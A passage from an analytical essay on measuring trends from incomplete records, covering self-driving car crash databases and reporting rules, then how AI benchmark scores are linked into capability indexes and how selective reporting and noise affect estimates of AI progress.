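The comparison's stated length of 85 months is wrong, because January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months. An 85-month period would run to January 2026. If the analysis did cover 85 months and counted the final 11, which are missing from the AIID, as zeros, it would have made the agreement look worse than it was.

### Two lists of different events

A low correlation is not clear evidence of biased reporting, because the two series cover different events. The official list covers California test cars. The AIID series includes incidents in other states and incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires a human to supervise the car. Some of its entries are not crashes, including two of the three incidents rated most severe. In one, the navigation app Waze sent drivers toward wildfires in 2017. The other concerns allegations in 2021 that Tesla had misrepresented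 its system.

The official list includes many collisions that would rarely make the news. Alam, Zhang and colleagues found in *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots in 970 California autonomous vehicle crash reports* that 27 percent of the crashes were rear-end collisions involving a stopped self-driving car. They also found that the reports describe the general situation well but seldom give enough detail to reconstruct how the vehicles interacted. The official record is therefore better for counting collisions than for judging what caused them.

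A fairer test would restrict the AIID series to crashes of California test cars and look for each one in the DMV's list. That would measure capture directly, but it would leave very few AIID incidents to work with, and the result would apply only to cars.

### The Cruise suspension

The two series differ most clearly on Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise paused its operations that month, and the DMV withdrew Cruise's permit for driverless cars after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash.

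Abraham and colleagues report that Cruise's official collision count then fell from between six and eight a month to almost zero. Their search for changepoints in Cruise's collisions found a break within three months of the suspension. The media-based AIID series, however, averaged 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attribute to a surge in coverage.

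This rise is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.705 after correction for testing 17 events). If the researchers standardized the raw counts, the rise equals about a third of an incident a month, or two incidents in half a year. The AIID did not reflect a large fall in official collisions, but this example is poor evidence that news coverage raised the count.

Cruise's official collision count also fell over several months. The DMV lists seven collisions in June 2023, four in July, four in August, three in September, two in October and none afterward. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise had agreed in August to halve its fleet after a series of disruptive incidents. This cut fits the August changepoint in the official data better than the October suspension does. Either way, collisions fell because Cruise's cars were driving less, so the fall doesn't show whether each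 mile had become safer.

The official list has no Cruise entry for October 2, so it appears to omit the crash that led to the suspension. The DMV gives no reason, but the car may have been operating under Cruise's deployment permit, which did not require a report. The AIID lists the crash as incident 726, but Abraham and colleagues date it to January 2023 in their analysis of severity. If their monthly series uses the same date, it places the most important event of 2023 nine months too early.

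### Incidents per mile

Abraham and colleagues used the official mileage to calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. The AIID recorded 39 incidents in that period, or 1.67 per million test miles. Monthly incidents were roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. They take this as a sign that growth in driving, not rising risk, explains the incident counts.

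The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The 95 percent interval implied by the p-value runs from a fall of about 0.8 incidents per million miles each year to a rise of 0.2. The data are therefore compatible with a steep fall, no change or a modest rise.

The incidents in the rate also include those involving commercial cars and cars in other states, while the miles cover only test driving in California. The size of this error changed over time. SCVNews, a local news site, reports that test driving fell from over 9 million miles to 4.5 million in the year to November 2024. Waymo's commercial service operated throughout that year, but the rate leaves out its miles. Suppose the AIID recorded ten incidents that year and commercial cars drove another 20 million miles. The rate would be 2.2 per million test miles but 0.4 per million total miles. The true rate may well have fallen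 faster than the study estimated.

Replacing the AIID's incidents with official collisions does not produce a clear trend either. The table combines the DMV's list with its mileage totals.

| Year to November | Listed collisions | Test miles | Collisions per million test miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 143 | Over 9 million | Under 16 |
| 2024 | About 88 | 4.5 million | About 20 |
| 2025 | About 135 | Over 9 million | Under 15 |

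The higher rate in 2024 could be due to chance, or to collisions involving commercial cars that companies reported voluntarily. Such figures are also easy to misread. The 789 collision reports that SCVNews gives for the year to November 2024 are almost certainly the DMV's running total since reporting began. If they all came from that year, the rate would be 175 per million miles.

### Can experts see what the statistics miss?

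Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can learn more from the AIID than an algorithm can. They removed the Tesla incidents, focused on California and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in driving. They read the reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion as shown by a crash in June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. In their conference abstract, they state that expert reading finds turning points that the statistics miss.

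The evidence for this is weak. The 2016 date falls before the comparison begins. The other two presumably correspond to the official changepoints of December 2021 and August 2023, which they miss by six and two months. With five changepoints in the official series, roughly three-quarters of months lie within six months of one, so dates picked at random would often match as closely.

The reading also dates Cruise's importance in California rather late. Cruise accounts for more than half of the roughly 60 collisions on the official list from the second half of 2019. The company had been adding to the official count for years before June 2022, though that may be a reasonable date for its commercial expansion.

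The researchers read the AIID reports themselves, and their paper presents that reading after the official results. They say they deliberately avoided companies' safety reports, but they don't describe a panel that worked without seeing the DMV data. A stronger test would give the AIID reports to several outside experts, have them commit to dates in advance, and score those dates against both the official changepoints and randomly chosen dates. The test would also need a less famous industry, because anyone who follows self-driving cars already knows when Cruise stopped.

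Reading the reports has some value because it shows that the Waze incident doesn't belong in a series about self-driving cars and that Cruise stopped operating. But Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

### The federal crash reports

Federal crash data cover both testing and commercial service, because the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, applies to automated driving whichever state permit a car has. But companies do not have to report their mileage or fleet size.

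How complete the mandatory reports are depends on the technology. Robotaxis record crashes in detail and send the data to their operator. Driver-assistance systems are mostly in privately owned cars, and some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. If the owner doesn't, the crash can go unreported despite the legal duty to report. NHTSA warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone.

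Crash reports also have to be deduplicated and filtered before they can be counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) started with 3,773 filings about automated driving from 2021 to 2026. Keeping only the latest version of each report and merging reports of the same crash removed 800. Jang also excluded parking lots, cases where the system was not driving and other events outside the study's scope, which left 2,450 crashes. Counting every filing would have overstated the number of crashes within that scope by 54 percent.

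Companies also fill in the same form differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Filtering the 2021 to 2024 reports for "None" gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576. An analyst using the narrower definition would miss Cruise's driverless crashes and see no effect when Cruise stopped operating.

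The written descriptions omit facts that appear elsewhere in the same reports. Jang used a language model to classify, from the descriptions, whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. Among 512 crashes where a separate field named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not reportable, and in 237 of those the description never mentioned the police. An incident database that relies on narratives has the same weakness, and usually has no separate field to check them against.

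When mileage is known, the same federal reports can support much stronger conclusions. Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues, which found that the rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent lower for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers in the same areas and years. That comparison is possible because Waymo, unlike most other operators, publishes its mileage.

### When the reporting rules change

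Even when reporting is mandatory, the share of crashes reported can change because regulators revise the rules. Since June 16, 2025, the federal rules have required reports of less severe crashes involving automated driving only when property damage exceeds a threshold, which the trade group ASA gives as $1,000. They also now generally require one company, instead of several, to report each crash. Both changes lower the number of reports even if the crashes themselves don't change.

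Reports grew enough to outweigh this. The Assembly's paper, prepared for a hearing in June 2026, counts 927 federal crash reports in the previous 12 months, nearly all under the narrower rules. More driving could explain much of the increase, but how much can't be determined from the federal data alone.

California changed its rules on April 28, 2026, after the period Abraham and colleagues studied. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) extends collision reporting to commercial cars and adopts the federal criteria. Test operators must now report their mileage monthly and commercial operators quarterly, with the first quarterly reports due by September 30, 2026. The California DMV regulations keep the federal criteria in force for commercial cars even if the federal government rescinds its order.

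The new data should give a far better denominator, but the new counts won't be directly comparable with the old series. Including commercial cars will raise the count, and excluding some minor collisions will lower it.

One remedy is to count only crashes serious enough to be reportable under both the old and new rules. Jang's strictest definition of a serious crash, which requires an airbag deployment or an injury above a certain severity, comes close. Using it would make the federal series much less sensitive to the damage threshold, but it keeps only 103 of the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024. Under the Poisson model, this raises the random error in the total from about 3.5 percent to 10 percent. The larger random error is usually worth accepting because the analyst can calculate it, whereas the effect of a rule change is hard to estimate from the counts alone.

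## Putting incomplete benchmark results on one scale

Benchmark results can become hard to compare from one year to the next because developers stop running a test once their models answer nearly everything correctly, and move on to a harder one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. A table that spans several years therefore has scores for old models on old tests, scores for new models on new tests, and many empty cells.

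Averaging whatever scores exist can rank models backward, as it does for these three invented ones:

| Model | Old test | New test | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | | 90% |
| B | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| C | | 60% | 60% |

B beats A on the old test and C beats B on the new one, but A has the highest average and C the lowest. B would have the highest average if its developer had skipped the new test. The old test's ceiling is also a problem, because even a far better model can beat B by at most 5 points there.

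### How two tests become one scale

*Item response theory* estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test taker together. Education researchers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. Its basic formula is:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a score between 0 and 100 percent. The capability is *latent*, meaning that the analyst infers it from scores instead of observing it directly. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases past that point.

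Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 2.

| Capability | Expected score, difficulty 0 | Expected score, difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |

A model that scores 73 percent on the first test has a capability of 1 and should score 27 percent on the second. Another model that scores 73 percent on the second test has a capability of 3, which is two units higher even though the two models have the same score.

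This comparison works only if the analyst knows that the second test is two units harder, and the analyst can learn this only from models that took both tests. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) reverses the logistic function, giving about 1 for a score of 73 percent and −1 for 27 percent. One model that scores 73 percent on the first test and 27 percent on the second is therefore enough to put their difficulties two units apart. Without a model that took both, the second test could just as well be the easier one. If the second test's slope is also unknown, the analyst needs at least two models that took both tests and differ in capability.

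An error in the link affects every comparison that depends on it. Suppose the linking model had seen the first test's questions during training and scored 88 percent on it instead of 73. The second test would then look three units harder instead of two, and the estimated gap between the two models that each scored 73 percent would also grow from two units to three. Giving either test to a hundred more models would not correct the error if none of them took both.

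Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. The analyst therefore has to choose two reference values, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water.

The formula also shows why a test measures capability poorly when scores are near its ceiling. With a slope of 1, a rise from 73 to 74 percent adds 0.05 to a model's estimated capability, while a rise from 97 to 98 percent adds 0.42. A single error in the answer key of a 100-question test could cause the larger change.

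### The Rosetta Stone scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies this method to 1,324 published scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores fill about a fifth of the full table of models and benchmarks. The paper excludes models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they do little to link the tests. It uses WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019, as the reference, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

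That left 253 capabilities, difficulties and slopes to estimate, or about one for every five scores. The fit minimized the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme estimates.

Ho and colleagues then tested the method by repeatedly hiding a tenth of the scores and predicting them from the rest. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, and the predictions explained 86 percent of the variation. Their other fit statistics imply an error of about 7 points on the scores used for fitting. Part of the 86 percent comes from knowing which benchmarks are hard. Within single benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the method explained 71 percent of the variation on average. As with an incident map, hiding published results cannot show how well the method predicts unpublished ones.

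When a model had several scores on the same benchmark, for example from different prompts, the researchers kept the highest. This favors models that people test often. If three equivalent runs each have a standard error of 3 points, the best of them will be about 2.5 points too high on average. That would add 0.1 to the model's estimated capability if it scores near 50 percent on tests with a slope of 1.

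Ho and colleagues set each model's error bar on this scale by measuring how far its capability could move before the total misfit across all the data rose by 5 percent. These error bars are not confidence intervals, because they can grow when more data is added, which a proper standard error would not do. Doubling the data by adding unrelated models, for example, would roughly double the total misfit and widen every existing model's error bar by about 40 percent.

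For models that set a new record at release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The main analysis starts in 2023 because earlier data are sparse. Including the earlier data lowers the estimate to 0.42, just outside that interval, so the choice of start date affects the estimate about as much as random error does.

Comparing the Rosetta Stone scale with a different kind of measurement, the time horizon, gives some reason to trust it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a set success rate, measured by how long they take people. Capability on the scale explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. Under the fitted relationship, capability growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to time horizons doubling about every four months.

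### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same approach for a public index, which it updates as results arrive. The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the Rosetta Stone scale, so one Rosetta Stone unit equals about 24 index points.

Benchmarks differ in how finely they separate models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two with the same difficulty, 145.4. To raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but only within a narrow range of capability.

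The index moved to a Bayesian method on November 4, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The method starts with a wide range of possible values for every capability and difficulty, then narrows it according to how well each value explains the scores. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the noise shrinks near 0 and 100 percent. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points when the expected score is 50 percent, the standard deviation is 2 points when the expected score is 99 percent. But the curve is so flat at 99 percent that the error in capability is five times as large as at 50 percent, so the method gives that score little weight.

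Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent. A very hard new test shows why. If a model with a capability of 2.6 on the Rosetta Stone scale scores 2 percent, the test's difficulty is 6.5 if its slope is 1 and 4.5 if its slope is 2. Until some models do reasonably well, the scores can't show which is right. Ho and colleagues suspect that their own method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

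### Current values and the trend

The table shows selected values from Epoch AI's September 1, 2026 snapshot of the index. The intervals come from the earlier method, which refitted the index to 500 random resamples of the data.

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
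| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | 155.2 | 153.5 to 157.2 |

By November 17, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places.

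The two fixed models have no interval because the index measures everything relative to them. Their own measurement error shows up in the other models' values instead. If the data understated the true distance between the two by 10 percent, Claude Fable 5's lead of 12.5 points over GPT-5 should be about 11. GPT-5.1, which is close to a fixed model, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while GPT-4's is more than 9 points wide.

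The order of the leading models is not reliable. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported index values of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. By September, it was behind both. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new score for one model can slightly shift the index value of another whose own results have not changed. An index value, like an incident count, should therefore be reported with the date of the data used to calculate it.

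Models that set a new record gained 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier models and non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the record score would rise from 20 to 80 percent in about a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. The Rosetta Stone rate of 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points a year, although it covers a different period.

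Epoch AI fitted the faster trend to just 13 models. Two of them, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, beat the previous record by less than half a point, far less than the error in either value. Because the estimates are noisy, record-setters also tend to be models whose scores are too high by chance. If the trend continued, a record-setting model released on December 3, 2026, would have an index value of about 169, with a 90 percent interval of 165 to 175.

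### Same ranking, different spacing

A growth rate depends on the distances between models, and two scales can rank models in the same order but space them differently. If three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on one scale and 1, 1.5 and 2 on another, the ranking is the same but the second scale shows half as much progress.

This made a large difference in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which estimated how fast the price of using AI fell at a constant level of capability from January 2025 to July 2026. Average posted prices rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logarithms, so the whole decline came from buyers getting more capable models for similar money. The estimated decline therefore depends on how much more capable the models became.

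Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 scores covering 782 models and 64 benchmarks. The scores fill less than 8 percent of the model-by-benchmark table. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fixes the scale's zero and unit. Ten anchor benchmarks, with scores from both older and newer models, link the two groups. Where a model had several scores on one benchmark, Zhu kept them all as separate observations instead of taking the best.

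Some models in such a table have many scores and others only a few, so their capabilities are not equally certain. Zhu's main method carries this uncertainty into the price result. It draws several random capability values for each model from its plausible range, rather than using only the best estimate, so the values vary more for poorly measured models. However, the draws don't take price into account, which weakens the estimated link between capability and price to 61 percent of its strength under the best estimates.

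Zhu also checked whether the anchors worked the same way for models released at different times. Six of the nine testable anchors did not, possibly because their questions had leaked into the training data of newer models. The table shows the yearly fall in price with and without those six, converted from Zhu's logarithmic rates.

| Treatment of capability | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
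|---|---|---|
| Best estimate for each model | 59% | 32% |
| Random draws | 40% | 29% |

Removing the six anchors hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new ranks. It cut the contribution of rising capability by more than half when calculated from best estimates, but the change was smaller under random draws and could be due to chance. The main estimate of 40 percent is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 59 percent.

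Zhu's result shows that a plausible ranking is weak evidence for a growth rate. It does not show that the Epoch index exaggerates progress, since the two scales use different benchmarks and methods. Ho and colleagues support their scale partly by noting that its rankings match users' experience, but this does not test the distances between models. Their comparison with time horizons is more useful because it checks those distances as well as the order.

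### Predicting a score from a few questions

When a model has not taken a test, someone can also run it on a small sample of the questions. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predict a model's success rate on a benchmark from at most 31 answers. Their formula is:

predicted success rate = (2m + s) / (2 + n)

Here n is the number of answers seen, s is the number that succeeded, and m is a starting guess based on other benchmarks. The guess counts as much as two answers. If the guess is 60 percent and the model succeeds on 22 of 31 questions, the prediction is (1.2 + 22)/33, or 70 percent, with a standard deviation of about 8 points.

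The researchers tested this on 79 model-benchmark pairs. They measured error with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Always predicting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. The method scored 0.253 before seeing any answers and 0.174 after seeing 31.

The starting guess did not measurably improve the results. Averaged over all sample sizes, the method scored 0.2003 with the original guess and 0.1996 with a flat 50 percent instead. One reason is that in 46 of the 79 pairs, the method had no suitable record for the model and used the average across all models, which is close to 50 percent. In the other 33, it used the model's average success rate on other benchmarks without adjusting for their difficulty, the same kind of average that ranked models A, B and C backward.

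A linked scale could supply a better guess. Its typical error is 10 points, which is about the error from testing a model on 25 random questions if the model succeeds half the time. The benchmarks in the two studies differ, so this comparison is rough. The two methods complement each other because the scale can predict a result before anyone runs the test, and a few real answers can then correct the prediction. The method of Ergun and colleagues cannot replace the scale, because it treats each pair of model and benchmark separately and cannot compare models that took different tests.

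### One ability or several

All of these scales rate each model's capability with a single number, although a model can be good at programming and bad at interpreting images. Ho and colleagues found such differences in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in scores. The first is general capability, and the second, which Burnham calls "Claudiness," combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

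When benchmarks measure several abilities, a model's position on a single scale depends on which of its scores are missing. Suppose a model has a capability of 3 in coding and 1 in mathematics. If only its coding results are available, its estimated capability is 3. Adding results from an equal number of similar mathematics tests lowers the estimate to about 2, although the model has not changed. If developers gradually publish more coding results and fewer mathematics results, a general index will increasingly measure progress in coding.

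Ho and colleagues refitted their scale to 100 random selections of benchmarks, and 95 percent of the growth rates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. So the trend does not depend on one or two tests. But the researchers think the full set of benchmarks leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and a random selection keeps roughly the same mix of subjects. The check therefore provides little evidence about progress in subjects that few benchmarks cover.

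Separate scales for each subject are a partial remedy. Epoch AI publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general index of 160. A model needs only two informative scores to receive a subject index, so these indexes can be noisier than the general one. Dividing a sparse table by subject also leaves fewer scores to link the tests.

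### When the pattern across difficulty changes

Even within one subject, newer models may improve on hard questions without becoming equally reliable on easy ones. The formula does not allow for this because it gives each benchmark a single slope that applies to every model.

Suppose an analyst has used older models to establish that three tests have difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, each with a slope of 1. An older model with a capability of 2 scores as the formula predicts, including 50 percent on the middle test. A newer model also scores 50 percent on that test, but as the tests get harder, its performance declines only half as fast as the older model's.

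| Test difficulty | Older model's score | Capability it implies | Newer model's score | Capability it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 2 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 12% | 2 | 27% | 3 |

The older model gets the same estimate from every test, but the newer one appears worse, equal or better depending on which test it took. Developers tend to drop easy tests and report hard ones, so the newer model would probably appear better. The index would then record real progress on hard questions but miss the decline on easy ones.

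The available checks do not settle whether this has happened. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that levels off at 0 and 100 percent, which predicted scores equally well. Both versions apply the same curve to old and new models, so the comparison tests the curve's shape, not whether it changed over time. The six anchors that Zhu flagged are more direct evidence that the link between capability and score has changed. Leaked questions could explain them, but so could a change in which questions models find hard.

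Results for individual questions could help separate the two. If newer models fail more of the easy questions than older models with the same total score, leaks alone would be unlikely to explain this. But only an average is available for many benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues worked with whole-benchmark scores.

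## Hidden results and the detection of faster capability progress

A linked scale can place a model only by its published results. Developers choose which tests to report and which models to release, and outside researchers choose which models to study, so these results are not a random sample. These choices can distort the *level* of measured capability, its *slope* (the rate of progress) or the *timing* of a change. As with incident counts, a constant error does not affect the slope, but a growing or shrinking error looks like a change in the rate of progress.

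### What gets into the capability record

| Choice | Level | Slope | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report their best tests and settings | Too high | Too steep if they become choosier | Little effect |
| Companies keep strong models internal | Too low | Too flat while the delay grows | Late |
| Outside studies test older models | Too low | Too flat while the gap widens | Late |
| Benchmark writers keep questions that current models fail | Too low for those models | Too steep just after launch | False jump at launch |

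Developers largely choose what to report and, as Stanford HAI's tables showed, publish capability results far more often than safety results. They also choose the test settings, such as the prompt or how long the model may reason. With a standard error of 3 points, the best of three equivalent runs is about 2.5 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 4.6. If developers try three settings one year and ten the next, and report the best score each time, published scores rise by about 2 points even if the models haven't improved.

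There is some evidence that developers are disclosing less. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an AI Index finding that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how openly developers describe their models, fell from 58 to 40 over the last two editions.

Companies also test their strongest models before releasing them, so public results lag behind private ones. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a three-month delay leaves the public record 3.5 points behind. Any speed-up also appears three months late. If the delay stays the same, the public record still rises at the right rate. If the delay grows to six months over a year, the public record rises by 10.5 points instead of 14, and progress seems to have slowed by a quarter.

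Benchmark writers can make progress look faster than it is by keeping only the questions that a current model fails. Suppose the model has an 80 percent chance of correctly answering each of 500 easier questions and a 20 percent chance for each of 500 harder ones. It fails about 100 easier and 400 harder questions, which become the benchmark, so it scores zero. A new model with the same chances but different luck would correctly answer about 80 of the 100 easier questions and 80 of the 400 harder ones, scoring 32 percent without being any more capable.

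### How far behind the published studies are

Gringras and Salahshoor searched a catalog of papers from January 2022 to April 2026 to find out how old the models in academic studies are. They found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of these, they used the Epoch index to compare the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time. In the median paper, the tested models were 10.45 points behind, or about nine months of progress at 14 points a year.

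The size of this gap is uncertain because only 18 percent of the full-text papers give a testing date. Among the 746 papers that give one and test a model with an index value, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Researchers who report dates may also take more care to test recent models. But if the audit's estimated dates for the other papers are too late, the audit compares their models with models that didn't exist yet at the time of testing and overstates the gap.

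The gap between the frontier and the models in the median paper widened by 4.07 points a year. If the frontier gained 14 points a year, those models gained only about 10, so someone relying on these papers would underestimate the rate of progress by 29 percent. The gap can widen even if researchers have not become slower. With a constant nine-month delay, it grows from about 5 points to 10.5 when the frontier's growth doubles from 7 to 14 points a year.

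The settings used in a test can also hide a model's capability. Only 21 percent of full-text papers on reasoning models say whether reasoning was switched on, and about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Any particular conclusion may still be right, because the best model available might have failed the same test.

### Comparing one trend line with two

The simplest test for a speed-up compares a straight line with a bent one, the hinge model used earlier for incident counts:

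capability = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

The speed-up is (b + c)/b, where b is the slope before date T and b + c is the slope after it. The bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more free parameters, so a closer fit is only weak evidence of a speed-up, especially if the analyst chose T to get the best fit.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* judges each candidate curve on data left out of the fit, because an unnecessary bend tends to follow noise and make these predictions worse. Three of the four measures examined showed strong evidence of a speed-up relative to a single line from 2023 onward: the Epoch index, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines predicted best, but they can also beat a single line when the true trend curves smoothly without a break.

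The size and date of the speed-up depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index's top score began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, while time horizons began growing 40 percent faster that October.

### How often the test raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the models' true capabilities. They generated scores on benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty for models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the leading models' estimates and declared a speed-up if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

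With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months when every model sped up. Increasing the noise eightfold, from half to four times the baseline level, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter did.

When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method also raised false alarms of a speed-up 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an analyst initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a speed-up, and the method never misses a real one, the chance after an alarm is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40 percent, so the alarm is more likely to be false than true. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

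Quick detection and frequent false alarms probably have the same cause. A slope fitted to two or three months of data is very noisy, so the estimated ratio can easily exceed the threshold whether or not the true rate has changed.

On real data, the method estimated a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterward. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the method's threshold of 2, so the result did not count as a detection. The estimate is more useful than this pass-or-fail result, since a ratio of 2.01 would have counted as a detection on nearly identical evidence.

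### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

The time horizons used to check the Rosetta Stone scale come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve:

probability of success = logistic(s × (log₂ h − log₂ task length))

Here h is the *50 percent time horizon*, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and s is how quickly the success rate falls with each doubling of length. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve reaches 80 percent success.

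In late 2025, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a record at the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the upper end of the confidence interval was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited test data. The 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so the apparent progress depended on the success rate chosen.

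The two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, which makes s about 0.4, a very flat curve. At that slope, a model with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes succeeds on 50 percent of tasks of that length, and one with a horizon of 20 hours succeeds on 70 percent of them. The Decoder mentions only 14 samples, presumably tasks in the range that matters for this estimate. With 14 tasks and a true success rate of 50 percent, the 95 percent interval is roughly 24 to 76 percent, too wide to tell the two models apart. About 100 tasks would narrow it to 40 to 60 percent.

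This error is mostly random, but it is large compared with the trend. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and at that rate an increase from 4 hours 49 minutes to 20 hours would take about eight months. If a model solves every task in the set, the data put no upper limit on its horizon.

METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure." *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

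Longer tasks reduce one problem but can introduce another, because METR has to estimate how long some of them would take people. If those estimates were double the true times, a horizon that depended on them would also be doubled, an error equivalent to four months of progress. Only the newest models reach such tasks, so the error would make the recent trend too steep.

The choice of tasks also limits how far a horizon applies to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic grading favors clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. The shorter horizons are a strong reason not to treat benchmark horizons as workplace horizons. The evidence of slower growth is weaker, because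 Naam compares OpenAI's measurements with extrapolations of METR's chart, not with new benchmark measurements over the same months.

### What internal data showed at Anthropic

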